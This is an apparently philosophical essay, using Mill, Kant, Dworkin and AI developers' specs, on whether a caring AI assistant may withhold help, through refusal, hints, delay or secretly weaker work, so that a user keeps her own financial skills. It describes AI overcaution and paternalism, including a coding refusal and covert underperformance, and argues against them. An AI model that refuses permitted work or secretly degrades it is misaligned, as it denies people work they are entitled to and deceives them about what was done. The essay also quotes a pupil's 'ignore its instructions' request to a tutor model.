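That reply would be a textbook case of paternalism from a colleague, but the assistant may have produced it without anyone intending it to protect users' skills. Another user replied that the assistant had handled much longer files without refusing, which makes a deliberate rule less likely. Some commentators suggested that the model had learned this kind of reply from programming help forums, where experienced people often tell beginners to work things out for themselves. If so, no one acted for the programmer's good, and neither Dworkin's definition of paternalism nor Sunstein's applies.

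Cornell, by contrast, argues that the wrong of paternalism doesn't depend on intention, so a message that treats an adult as unable to judge what he needs to learn could be objectionable whatever produced it. That seems right about the programmer's complaint, since he was trying out a product to write code for him and received a patronising message. The cause matters more to the company, which would fix an accident of training differently from a policy it had chosen.

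### Defaults, hints, delay, refusal and secretly weaker work

The mildest way to withhold help is a default that the woman can switch off. The assistant might explain each form and ask her to fill in the easy boxes unless she changes a setting. Sunstein favours something close to this, "simplified active choosing", in which an institution asks people whether they want to choose or would rather have the default. He admits that even this question imposes a little on people who don't want to be asked anything. An assistant can keep that imposition small only by remembering her answer. If it asks again with every letter from the bank, answering will soon become part of the administration she wanted to avoid.

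Giving only hints imposes more on the woman, because she can get the AI's help with her tax return only if she does much of it herself. Dworkin lists imposing requirements or conditions among clear cases of interference, along with lying and threats of bodily compulsion. If she has paid for finished work, an AI that gives only hints has added a condition she never accepted.

The seriousness of a delay depends on its length and purpose. Even a soft paternalist could accept an AI that waits until the next morning to move all of a user's savings, so that it can check she meant it. An AI that delays her tax return for three weeks, so that she'll get impatient and start it herself, doesn't check whether she meant her request and may cost her a fine.

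If the AI refuses openly, she knows it won't help and can argue, change the setting if there is one, or go to an accountant that afternoon. An unexplained delay takes that chance away while she waits. So although open refusal gives her less help than hints do and may look harsher, the forms of withholding can't be ranked only by how much help the AI gives, because how much she knows about the withholding also matters.

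Secretly doing weaker work is the worst option in this respect. An AI that leaves out a deduction and lets her believe it has done its best deceives her about what she needs to know to look for help elsewhere. Whether or not other omissions interfere with autonomy, this one does, because Dworkin lists lying among the clear cases. On the Kantian views he describes, people may not lie even to stop someone from harming others, so they certainly may not lie to stop her from harming herself.

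Tsai gives a similar example. A patient agrees to one treatment and refuses another, but the doctor thinks the refused treatment is wiser and gives it while the patient is under anaesthetic. Like the patient, the woman can't object at the time. She may also be penalized for errors the AI introduced for her benefit. If she finds out, she has no way to tell which of its earlier work she can trust.

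### Her goal and her words

An AI should sometimes depart from a person's literal request to give her what she wants, which is different from withholding help. *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, by Martin, Lin and Olson, explains the difference with two lighters. A friend who wants to light a candle asks for a particular lighter. You know it doesn't work, so you bring him another one. A child asks for a working lighter to try out, and you hand him a toy so he won't get burned. You ignored the literal request both times, but only the child was denied what he wanted.

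Their experiments tested the second kind of case. Five-year-olds watched a child of their own sex on a screen ask for chocolate. They believed the child was in another room, and they could send either chocolate or fruit snacks. In one group, the child's mother reminded the child that chocolate always made them sick, and the child agreed. Only 5 of the 20 five-year-olds in that group sent the chocolate, compared with 15 of 20 in a group that heard nothing against chocolate. Nearly all the five-year-olds remembered the request, so forgetting does not explain the difference. But when the alternative was carrots, they did not override the request, even though chocolate would make the child sick.

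The experiments with children can't settle what an AI may do, but they suggest that people find it easier to override a request when they can offer something that still satisfies part of the wish. An AI could offer the woman such an alternative by suggesting that she merge three bank accounts and cancel two overlapping insurance policies, which would leave her with less to keep track of and no forms to learn. Unlike a refusal, that respects her wish for less paperwork.

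The lighter cases also suggest a rough way to tell service from overriding. Declining a request is service when the person has missed a fact that would change what they ask for, and overriding when they already know the facts and still want the help. Your friend will take the other lighter once you tell him that the first is broken, but the boy on the screen knew about the chocolate and still asked for it. Suppose the woman tells her AI to pay a bill, forgetting that she paid it last week. An AI that doesn't pay it again, and tells her why, is serving her. If it refuses to do her tax return so that she stays competent, it is overriding her, because she has already heard the prediction that she will lose the skill.

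The distinction is useful only if the goal is one the person would recognise as her reason for asking. Otherwise, a designer could describe the person's goal broadly, as wanting her life to go well, and claim that refusing serves it because staying competent would help. Almost any interference serves a goal described that broadly, including giving the child a toy lighter.

### Whether a caring AI has more leeway

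People accept things from a husband or an old friend that they would not accept from a stranger, and a caring AI might seem entitled to some of the same latitude. Tsai argues that close relationships make paternalism easier to justify. Several of his examples are refusals or omissions, such as ignoring a sister's request to stop at the liquor shop out of concern that she might become dependent on alcohol.

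He thinks people object to paternalism because it shows distrust of their competence and intrudes on their agency. Close relationships can weaken both objections. Friends and partners show each other their weaknesses and rely on each other not to exploit them, so a partner's worry that you can't manage something is less of an insult. They also share projects, such as bringing up children, which give each a legitimate interest in what the other does.

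Bengtson and Midtgaard, in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, dispute this argument piece by piece:

- A therapist or a paramedic also has stronger reasons than a stranger to look after someone, so intimacy isn't what supplies them.
- If a parent interferes with the other parent's drinking to protect their joint project of raising the children, the aim is the project, and the interference may not be paternalism at all.
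- Intimates usually know more about each other, but then the knowledge is doing the work, and a well-informed stranger could have it too.
- Trust can make interference worse. They imagine a woman who has told a friend all about her weakness for unreliable men, and whose friend then intercepts a message from one. She could fairly ask how the friend dared.

Their last point seems the strongest, because an AI that manages someone's paperwork will know much that she revealed only to get the work done. Baumann and Betzler (2025) take a middle position in *Paternalism in Friendship*. They hold that in typical cases reasons unrelated to the friendship determine whether paternalism is permissible, and that friendship affects only how good or bad it is.

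The most developed defence of Tsai's conclusion also gives the least support to an AI that refuses to help. In *How Relationships Mitigate Paternalistic Complaints (When They Do)*, Munch and Midtgaard (2026) compare a man who hides his partner's bottle opener because she drinks too much with a man who does the same to a stranger in the park. They think the partner has less to complain about than the stranger, and explain this by a *joint commitment*, one that two people make together to a shared goal. If her drinking threatens the relationship that she and the man have committed to, hiding the opener partly expresses her own will, even if she would resist it that evening.

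The strength of a complaint against interference therefore depends on what the two have committed to. A couple who have agreed never to interfere with each other's goals have a stronger complaint than strangers do. If the woman and her AI have a joint commitment at all, it is to getting her paperwork done, so an AI that refuses is working against it. This would be different if she had taken the AI on as a tutor, because she would then have agreed to be given hints.

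It is also unclear whether an AI can be a party to such a commitment. Munch and Midtgaard describe commitments as mental states that reflect an exercise of the will, and people disagree about whether AI systems have mental states. Most of the other features of intimacy are missing or one-sided. Bengtson and Midtgaard assume that intimates care about each other and that neither is paid to look after the other. This excludes even a commercial therapist, and an assistant that someone subscribes to looks more like the therapist than like an intimate. The AI may have years of shared history with the woman and more information about her finances than her sister has. But she has shown it her weaknesses without seeing any of its own, and it doesn't depend on her for anything comparable.

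That imbalance matters on Tsai's own view, because he observes that when one person steps in for another, the two may temporarily stop being equals. He thinks close relationships can withstand this because each person depends on the other. An AI and its user don't depend on each other in this way, so when the AI repeatedly decides what she should learn, there is no such balance to restore. Schroeder describes wrongful paternalism as treating someone as if you were their parent when you aren't. A user's closeness to an AI doesn't make it her parent, and may make a refusal hurt more.

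Tsai also contrasts personal paternalism, which people resent mainly as an insult, with institutional paternalism, which they resent mainly because it limits their choices. People can resent an AI assistant's refusal for both reasons. The assistant addresses the woman by name and knows what is in her bank letters, so its refusal seems like a judgement about her. It may also be applying a policy that its developer wrote for millions of customers. An accountant with the same worry would tell her so, offer to show her the books, and then file the return.

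## Reasons for withholding that appeal to the person's own good

An accountant who warns his client and then files her return has not withheld help. Anyone who thinks a caring AI should go further and refuse to help needs a reason, and the most obvious one is the person's own good. At least five arguments appeal to it. They leave aside harm to other people and any instructions the person gave in advance, which would justify a refusal on other grounds.

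### She may not know what she is asking for

Soft paternalists make the most modest argument. They accept that the person may hand over her money and paperwork, but doubt that she has really chosen what will follow.

1. An AI should follow a request because it shows what the person wants.
2. A request shows this only if the person understands what it is likely to lead to.
3. The woman may not realise that she will become unable to check the AI's work.
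4. So the AI may hold off until it has told her and she has understood.

In *On Liberty*, Mill allows a bystander to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". The bystander may do this only if there is no time to warn the man and he is certain to fall. If there is only a danger, Mill thinks the man alone can judge whether he has reason enough to risk it, so others may warn him but not stop him. Mill makes an exception for children and people too delirious, excited or absorbed to think.

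Neither condition holds for the woman. Skills fade over years, so the AI has plenty of time to warn her. We are assuming that she will lose the skill, but the loss may not hurt her, since she may never meet a dishonest adviser or have a dispute with the tax office. It is up to her to decide whether a life without paperwork is worth that risk.

Mill's remarks on the sale of poisons suggest how demanding the check may be. He would make sellers label a dangerous drug, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" what it is. He would not make every buyer produce a doctor's certificate, because that would always add expense and would sometimes keep the drug from people with a legitimate use for it. Telling the woman what she stands to lose is like the label, and testing whether she can follow her own accounts is like the certificate. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which argues that chatbots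 should owe their users duties of care and loyalty, similarly describes an AI with such duties as an adviser and not a moral authority.

A defender of withholding could reply that people can hear a warning without taking it in. Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1971) distinguishes three smokers. One doesn't know the facts and needs education and warnings. Another knows them and wants to stop, but lacks the willpower. The third knows them but gives them too little weight because the illness is far off. The woman may resemble the third smoker, since she faces the paperwork tonight, while the loss of her skill is years away.

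Dworkin would let the state intervene in some cases like the third smoker's, if the danger is severe and far-reaching. But someone must first show, or at least argue, that the person would choose differently if they weighed the consequences accurately. That is plausible for many smokers but much less so for paperwork, because plenty of people who know what they are giving up still hire an accountant. Once the woman has heard a specific warning and asked again, this argument gives the AI no further reason to refuse.

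### Selling oneself into slavery

Mill thought that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void. This is the best-known exception to his own principle, and it looks more promising for a defender of withholding because it applies even to people who understand what they are choosing. The parallel argument about the woman would run as follows.

1. The reason to leave people's choices alone is respect for their freedom.
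2. That reason does not cover a choice by which someone gives up future freedom.
3. By handing over her finances the woman gives up part of hers, because she will become unable to run them or to judge how well someone else does.
4. So respect for her freedom does not require the AI to do as she asks.

Mill supports the second premise partly by arguing that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is good for him, or at least bearable. A worker who stays in a job he could leave keeps providing such evidence, but a slave who stays does not, because he can't leave.

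The third premise is the weak one because, unlike a slave, the woman keeps the right to end the arrangement. She can also relearn how to read a pension statement, or pay someone to read it for her, though relearning will be harder the longer she has been out of practice, and probably harder at eighty than at forty.

Reliance also comes in degrees. She might leave the forms to the AI and decide for herself how much to save, or hand over everything and read a one-page summary each spring. Unlike the man who signs himself into slavery, she stays free however much she hands over. Mill thought his reasoning about slavery applied far more widely, but was limited everywhere by the necessities of life, which continually require people to accept restrictions short of giving up their freedom. Depending on a competent helper seems to be one of those restrictions.

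Even a close parallel wouldn't support a refusal. Mill concludes that neither the law nor public opinion should enforce the contract. Applied to the woman, this would cancel a term forbidding her ever to take back her accounts, but it would not stop the AI from paying this month's bills. Mill also thought that people bound to each other in matters that concern nobody else should be able to release each other. He cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that engagements involving personal services should never be legally binding beyond a limited time. An AI that takes this seriously should make itself easy to leave by keeping complete records and making sure she holds her own passwords.

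Mill also writes in the same chapter that someone who has encouraged another person to rely on him takes on obligations that other considerations may outweigh but that he can't ignore. This counts against stopping late, and it helps explain why her claim on the AI grows stronger once it has done her taxes for years.

### Mental education and the good despot

Mill thought that people should do some things for themselves even when officials would do them better. At first glance, this is the closest he came to endorsing a duty to preserve people's competence.

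1. Doing a task oneself strengthens one's judgement and gives one a working knowledge of the subject.
2. This "mental education" can be worth more than having the task done better.
3. An AI that does all the woman's paperwork deprives her of it.
4. So the AI should leave at least some of the work to her.

Mill's examples are juries, local government, and businesses and charities run by voluntary associations. He recommends them because they take people out of "the narrow circle of personal and family selfishness" and accustom them to managing joint concerns. That reason doesn't extend to a household budget, which is a personal and family matter. He also says these are questions of development, not liberty, so he isn't offering a reason to limit anyone's liberty.

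The passage is about what a government should take on. Mill's first objection to government action is that nobody is as fit to conduct a piece of business, "or to determine how or by whom it shall be conducted", as the people with a personal interest in it. This favours the woman, since she has chosen who will conduct hers.

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill makes an argument that fits an AI surprisingly well. He disputes the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. Even if a ruler with "superhuman mental activity" ran everything well, Mill thinks, few people would take the trouble to think if their thinking could have no practical effect. The nation would keep some intelligence, because individuals and families would still have to do "the common business of life" for themselves.

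An AI that manages bills, insurance and pensions takes over that remaining business, so the woman could end up with less practice at it than the despot's subjects. Her agreement would not have reassured Mill much, because people under his good despotism also consent to the "abdication of their own energies". He even thought that in a country at all advanced, a good despot does more harm than a bad one, because comfortable people lose the spirit to resist.

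But the subjects of Mill's despot are passive because he has absolute power. Their opinions change nothing, and disobeying him is a crime. The woman still controls the AI through her instructions, and she may still use her own judgement in her work, friendships and politics. Mill's fear would be more realistic if people handed over nearly everything or could no longer take it back.

Mill's argument also counts against an AI that withholds help to improve people. He imagines a despot who keeps absolute power but lets the people manage much of their own business. Their abilities would grow, which Mill thinks would remove much of the harm. Yet they could never forget that they held their freedom "on sufferance", because the despot could withdraw it. An AI that decides which of her own affairs the woman must manage puts her in a similar position, even though she gets practice from managing them.

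Mill rejected the idea of improving adults by making things harder to get. Some of his contemporaries wanted fewer beer-houses so that working people would meet less temptation. He replied that such a policy suits only a society that treats those people as children or savages and puts them under "an education of restraint". He also held that a tax meant only to make drink harder to obtain differs from a ban only in degree. An AI that gives hints instead of answers, so that delegating becomes tiresome, acts like such a tax on the woman's choice. Mill did accept compulsion for children. He proposed yearly examinations to make sure that they acquired and retained a minimum of general knowledge, but he wanted examinations beyond that minimum to be voluntary.

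Mill's remarks on mental education therefore limit what a ruler may take over, but they don't permit anyone to refuse help to an adult who wants it. He thought the mischief begins when a government stops informing and advising people and instead "bids them stand aside and does their work instead of them". This does seem to count against an assistant that takes over the woman's bills before she has asked, but here she has chosen to stand aside.

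### A duty to improve herself

Another argument says that the woman owes it to herself to stay capable, whether or not this makes her happier.

1. Everyone has a duty to develop his or her own abilities.
2. An AI that does all her paperwork helps the woman neglect that duty.
3. Someone who cares about a person should help her fulfil her duties, not neglect them.
4. So the AI should withhold the work.

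Kant accepts the first premise in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797). He says everyone has a duty to pursue their own perfection and the happiness of others, but not their own happiness or the perfection of others. A person's perfection consists in being able to set her own ends by her own idea of duty, and nobody else can have a duty to do what only she can do. Kant adds that others can force me to act, but they can't force me to make something my end. An AI might get the woman to fill in a tax form by refusing to do it for her, but it can't make her adopt financial independence as a goal.

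This reasoning applies better to character than to skills like bookkeeping. People can learn arithmetic from a teacher they resent, and they may remember it even if learning it was never their own goal. So Kant hasn't shown that withholding would fail to keep her competent. But he has given a reason to deny that her self-improvement could be the AI's duty, which is enough to block the argument.

Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, read the passage as a rejection of moralistic paternalism. On their reading, friends may help someone improve herself, but she must start and direct the process. Shaping an adult as a good parent shapes a child, even from wholly altruistic motives, fails to respect her as a rational being. An AI that appeals to her happiness instead faces another of Kant's limits. Baron and Fahmy quote him as saying that he can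 benefit people only according to their own ideas of happiness, with exceptions for young children and the insane.

The duty to develop one's abilities is also loose. No principle fixes how far someone must go, and Kant largely lets people choose which talents to develop because their circumstances differ so much. A woman who neglects her accounts to learn the cello has not obviously failed in this duty. Kant does say that people should prepare for whatever ends they may later adopt, and being able to handle money is useful for most ends. That gives her a reason to think twice, but the decision is still hers.

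Three other remarks of Kant's might seem to help the AI:

- **Declining to help.** Kant says I may decline to give people things that they count as part of their happiness and I don't, provided they have no right to demand them. But this is a permission not to join in, and using it to train her would bring back the aim of perfecting her. It would not cover work she has paid for. It also makes most sense for someone who would otherwise have to sacrifice some of his own welfare, and the AI gives up no evening to do her accounts.
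- **Avoiding temptation.** We should not tempt people into things that their conscience may later hold against them. That might count against an AI that presses her to hand over more and more, but she made this request herself.
- **Thankless help.** Kant sees a "bitter merit" in promoting someone's true welfare when that person doesn't recognise it. He has the ungrateful in mind, though, and nothing in the remark suggests that we may overrule them.

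### What she would agree to if she knew better

Some philosophers justify paternalism by appealing to hypothetical agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view contractualism and describes its test as whether all of us would agree to the interference, "given suitable knowledge and suitable motivation".

1. Interfering with someone is justified if she would agree to it under those conditions.
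2. A well-informed and clear-headed woman would want protection against becoming dependent without really meaning to.
3. So the AI may withhold the work, even though the actual woman objects.

In his 1971 essay, Dworkin compares paternalistic laws to "social insurance policies" that rational people would take out against their own weaknesses. He thinks they would want some goods, such as health, whatever else they wanted from life, and he notes that others defend compulsory schooling in the same way. They would also want protection against decisions that are far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible, decisions made under extreme pressure, and dangers they don't properly appreciate.

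Handling money is useful for almost any plan, so the woman's case has something in common with Dworkin's examples. But the terms of his insurance policy are mild. Even for suicide, he thinks rational people would reject an absolute ban and accept some kind of enforced waiting period. He imagines a board of a psychologist and someone the applicant has picked. The applicant would have to talk with the board but wouldn't need its approval. It is hard to believe that people who would accept no more than that before a suicide would accept an indefinite refusal to do their tax returns.

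He adds two safeguards. The authorities must show what harm they expect and how likely it is, and they must choose the least restrictive alternative even if it is very expensive or inconvenient. An AI, for example, could wait a week before taking over the pension, go through the main decisions with her once a year, or arrange for an independent accountant to check its work.

The weak point is the description of the imaginary woman. If being "clear-headed" includes caring a good deal about financial independence, she will agree to the refusal only because whoever described her gave her that preference. Dworkin faces the same difficulty with a driver who knows the risks and still finds a seat belt too much trouble. He thinks the driver is weighing his values wrongly, partly because the driver would admit after a serious accident that the inconvenience wasn't so bad. After a fraud, the woman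 might similarly admit that doing her own accounts wouldn't have been so bad. But her view would depend on what had happened to her. If she had spent her evenings on accounts for thirty years and there had been no fraud, she might wish she had handed them over.

Dworkin describes another kind of consent, in which parents in effect bet that a child will one day see the point of their restrictions. An AI that made the same bet on an adult user would have trouble telling whether it had won. The user might become proud of her skill and be glad the AI had refused to help, but she might have been just as glad if it had done the work for her. In that case, her later approval can't show which policy was right.

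### Delegating as a use of autonomy

Deciding who will do a job is itself a way of governing one's life, as Sunstein argued about people who choose not to choose. The woman therefore exercises her autonomy when she hands over the job, but all five arguments address only how the handover affects it.

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher describes a similar case from his own life. He is bad at tracking his spending, finds it "mind-numbingly boring" and had tried and failed several times before his bank offered software that sorts his spending, displays it in charts and suggests how to budget and save. He has no doubt that he is losing some mental ability as a result, since he no longer tries to keep track in his head, but he is also saving more money each month.

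Danaher turns this into a rule for users. If a task matters mainly for its results and there is little risk of losing the assistant, the loss of skill may not be a problem. If doing the task is valuable in itself, or the risk is high, people should probably keep up the ability. Most paperwork matters only for its results, but the risk of losing the assistant is harder to judge. Danaher thinks total disconnection is rare nowadays, but a price rise or a locked account could also cut the woman off.

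He also points out that mental effort is scarce. In research he cites, people short of money did worse on tests of fluid intelligence, by up to 15 IQ points in one study, because their worries took up so much of their attention. An assistant could relieve them of some of that burden, so an AI that withholds help to keep people sharp might leave some of them with less mental capacity for everything else.

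Danaher's example supports only part of what the woman wants. The software made him more aware of what he spends, and he still decides what to do about it, whereas she wants to stop looking. Her case falls under his discussion of autonomy, which uses three conditions from the philosopher Joseph Raz: a person must choose for reasons she can understand, have enough worthwhile options, and be free from coercion and manipulation. Danaher argues that someone who follows advice she doesn't understand can still understand her reasons for deferring to it. The woman has such reasons on the first day, since she dislikes the work and expects the AI to do it well. He says a serious problem arises only if deferring becomes completely automatic.

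*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes rules for AI that behaves like a person, argues that someone may be entirely satisfied after gradually outsourcing her judgement, so her apparent consent is no evidence of autonomy. It recommends looking at how she came to decide: whether she had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own, and whether she could have disagreed. This is a fair objection to treating her contentment after years of relying on an AI as proof that all is well. But a satisfied user may also have decided freely, and the AI can ask these questions to find out while it does the work.

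Ellerman (2025), in *External Assistance to Autonomy*, is much more suspicious of help. He thinks helpers commonly damage people's ability to help themselves, either by overriding them with a plan imposed through rewards and penalties or by undercutting them with generosity that removes their reason to make an effort. Total delegation fails a test he quotes from Mill, that assistance is acceptable only if it doesn't replace "the person's own labour, skill, and prudence".

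Yet a refusal meant to make the woman learn also fails by Ellerman's standards, because it uses the loss of help as a penalty to push her along a path the AI has chosen. He quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who asked how a teacher could "conscript" a pupil "into volunteering" and answered that it can't be done. Ellerman concludes that real help towards independence has to be indirect, giving people the means to act and leaving the direction to them. In one of his examples, a father with ten minutes to teach his child English words could either explain a handful of them or show the child how to use a dictionary.

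An AI could spend ten minutes showing the woman where her statements are and which figures to question. But the child with the dictionary presumably wants to know what words mean, whereas the woman doesn't currently want to understand her pension. Ellerman writes mostly about students, clients and poor countries, for whom independence is the purpose of the help, and about charity that in effect rewards people for staying in need. The woman is more like someone who hires an accountant. She is able to act for herself, and has done so by handing off a task she dislikes. If she later wants to understand her pension, the AI can teach her in the way Ellerman recommends. Until then it can only offer to, because he holds that the motive to learn has to come from the learner.

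## Following instructions or promoting welfare: what each alignment target implies

Ellerman's advice is for helpers who can decide the purpose of their help themselves. An AI's developer largely decides that purpose by training the AI towards some target, and AIs trained towards different targets will handle the same tax return differently.

Gabriel's 2020 paper lists six things an AI might be aligned with. In the money-and-paperwork case they work out roughly as follows.

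| Target | What the AI does | What that means for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | It does the work and adds nothing |
| Intentions | What she means by her instructions | It does the work and keeps the records she would expect |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | It does the work, if she has always avoided paperwork |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | It does the work, unless knowing the consequences would change her mind |
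| Interests | What is objectively best for her | It depends on what makes her life go well |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or society defines it | It depends on whether overriding her is wrong |

The AI would pay her bills whether it followed her instructions, her intentions or her revealed preferences, but what else it should do depends on which of these it follows. An AI that follows her literal words needn't warn her that she is losing the ability to manage her finances, because she didn't ask for a warning. One that follows her intentions would probably mention it, since people who hand over their accounts don't usually intend to be helpless if the service shuts down.

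Her behaviour could also contradict her words. If she says she wants nothing to do with money but checks her balance every evening, an AI guided by revealed preferences has some reason to keep her involved. Her behaviour becomes weaker evidence of what she wants the longer the AI handles all her finances. After five years she won't be opening letters from the bank, but that will mostly show that she hasn't needed to.

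Informed preferences are the first target on the list that could require the AI to refuse. In this case they probably don't, because she has heard the forecast and still wants the work done. To get a different answer, a designer has to imagine that she is also more patient or cares more about independence, which is the same problem hypothetical agreement had. Informed people also have preferences about who decides. She might admit that she would be better off if she could read a pension statement, and still not want software to make her learn. An AI that serves her informed preferences has to count that preference too.

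To serve her interests, an AI needs some account of what is good for people. Laukkonen and colleagues sort theories of well-being into four families, which disagree about her:

- **Hedonic theories** count pleasure and life satisfaction. They favour doing the work, unless a later fraud would cost her more happiness than the free evenings bring.
- **Conative theories** count the satisfaction of desires, including informed desires and the desires people wish they had. They also favour doing the work, unless she wishes she were someone who wanted to manage her own money.
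- **Objective list theories** hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. The usual lists include understanding the world, which counts for withholding, and personal autonomy, which both sides can claim.
- **Perfectionist theories** value the excellent use of human capacities, such as practical wisdom. They give the best case for withholding, although knowing what to delegate may be part of practical wisdom.

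Even on the theories that favour withholding help, a refusal serves her interests only if it gets her to do the work herself, and the trials don't show that it would.

How much an AI aligned with values interferes depends on the values. If it accepts Mill's view that adults should run their own affairs, it does a user's tax return even when doing so is bad for her. So an AI doesn't become steadily more paternalistic as one goes down Gabriel's list of alignment targets. It may do the return if aligned with her informed preferences, refuse if aligned with her interests, and do it if aligned with values.

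Gabriel looks for fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than trying to find the true morality and build it in. A principle that lets an AI refuse to do competent adults' paperwork for their own good seems unlikely to qualify, because it would have to be acceptable to followers of Mill and to people who simply want to save time.

### Anthropic: reliance that people would endorse

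Anthropic's rules for its Claude models draw on several of these targets at once. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, reject both naive instruction-following and pleasing the user as accounts of helpfulness. They ask Claude to pay attention to five things about the person it is helping:

- **Immediate desires** are what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally. The woman wants her paperwork done.
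- **Final goals** are the motives behind the request. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. It should likewise tell the woman if her insurer is overcharging her.
- **Background desiderata** are standards people hold without stating them. She would probably expect Claude not to move her savings to another bank without asking.
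- **Autonomy** covers the user's right to decide things within her own life. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it her way.
- **Well-being** means giving weight to the user's long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic or dishonest.

A duty to preserve people's competence would have to fall under well-being, where Askell and colleagues address reliance directly. They write that Claude shouldn't try to foster excessive reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

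This is a test of *reflective endorsement*, the approval a person would give to a form of reliance after thinking it over. Like the person who wants the code, the woman has asked for finished work and turned down the lesson. But someone who receives code usually finds out soon whether it runs. The woman is handing over a whole area of her life, and relying on the AI will make her worse at noticing when something goes wrong. She needs to reflect on the arrangement as a whole, because any single bill will always seem fine to delegate.

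The timing of her reflection also matters. She can consider the forecast today and tell the AI what she concludes, whereas her answer in ten years would depend on her luck and on what she had got used to by then. The test is riskiest when an AI applies it on her behalf without telling her, because "would endorse" then means only that the AI predicts she would.

The exception for dependence that isn't in the person's interest does not clearly support withholding help. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone who relies on Claude for emotional support, and they don't suggest that Claude should refuse. It can give the support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it. They also warn against *fostering* reliance, which an AI would do if it pressed the woman to hand over her insurance before she had thought of it. Declining work she has asked for is a different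 act and needs its own justification.

Other passages make a refusal harder to defend. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and they say that being unhelpful is never trivially "safe". They note that people generally see paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, but recognise support for someone's growth as real care, so both sides of the woman's case can cite them for support.

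Anthropic mostly leaves such conflicts to the model's judgement and accepts that this makes the model's behaviour less predictable. Claude might treat the same request differently when one user sounds tired and another sounds decided, which would be sensible if it read them correctly. Askell and colleagues also think that training a model on narrow rules can have broad side effects. A model trained always to recommend professional help when people discuss emotional topics, even if this doesn't help them, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person. By the same reasoning, a model trained always to make people learn might start treating everyone as a pupil, though nobody seems to have tested this.

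### OpenAI: following a chain of command

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, starts from instructions. It ranks them in a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. A few rules are fixed, and most of the rest are defaults that apply until someone with enough authority changes them.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. In one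 of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking for an ethical justification.

This argument is about the good of society, while the woman's case is about her own good, so someone could agree that an AI shouldn't try to improve the world uninvited and still want it to look after its user. But if a company shouldn't decide what is good for society, it is hard to see why it should decide what is good for one customer, who has a better claim than anyone to decide that herself.

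The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* deals with individuals more directly. The assistant should think about how to help users with their long-term goals, but must not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor imply. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own. Keeping the woman financially competent would also be an unstated goal, and she has more or less ruled it out.

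That version also raises the question of whether someone who asks for code should get an explanation or just code that runs. OpenAI handles such questions with guidelines, the weakest kind of default, which context alone can override. It says it puts as many instructions as possible at this level, partly to avoid being paternalistic. A user who says "I don't want to learn this" therefore clearly overrides a guideline. Both OpenAI and Anthropic would have the AI just provide the code, OpenAI because the user's wishes outrank the default, and Anthropic because the user would endorse the reliance.

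But a chain of command can also require an AI to withhold help. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that may only give hints, and a ninth-grade pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints. It doesn't need to assess whether the struggle is good for the pupil, because the developer has already decided that.

If the woman's bank told its own assistant to coach customers through their forms, an assistant that followed the chain of command would coach her. So an instruction-following AI can still act paternalistically, but on someone else's judgement. OpenAI expects developers who restrict users too much to lose out in an open market. People disagree about whether that gives developers enough authority to withhold help.

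### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

For most of its history, the Model Spec treated autonomy as the right to decide. The February 2025 version aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to use and customise the tool, and the October 2025 version kept that wording (OpenAI, 2025). In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

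*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, also reports a new principle of helping users understand and decide for themselves. This language is much closer to treating autonomy as an ability. Taken alone, it could justify an AI making the woman read her own bank statements.

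OpenAI added the guidance on agency as a default, though, and explicit instructions override its defaults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's criticism of two kinds of model. One follows instructions only literally, or aims only for immediate approval, and so fails in cases that people didn't foresee. The other "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and so replaces the person's judgement with its own and risks paternalism.

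OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. A model can raise these points, for instance when someone is about to send an angry email. But its guess about what the user would decide after more thought doesn't count as the user's own choice. Mowshowitz similarly says an AI should warn people who are about to do something idiotic, then let them do it.

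Both companies therefore care about what people would think on reflection, but they use it differently. Anthropic uses what the woman would endorse to help determine whether her reliance is acceptable, while OpenAI lets the model invite her to reflect but leaves the decision to her. This makes no difference if she is willing to talk it over. But if she won't discuss it and the AI is confident she would change her mind, then under OpenAI's rule the AI should do the work. Anthropic's test leaves some room for holding back, although its warnings about paternalism weigh against this.

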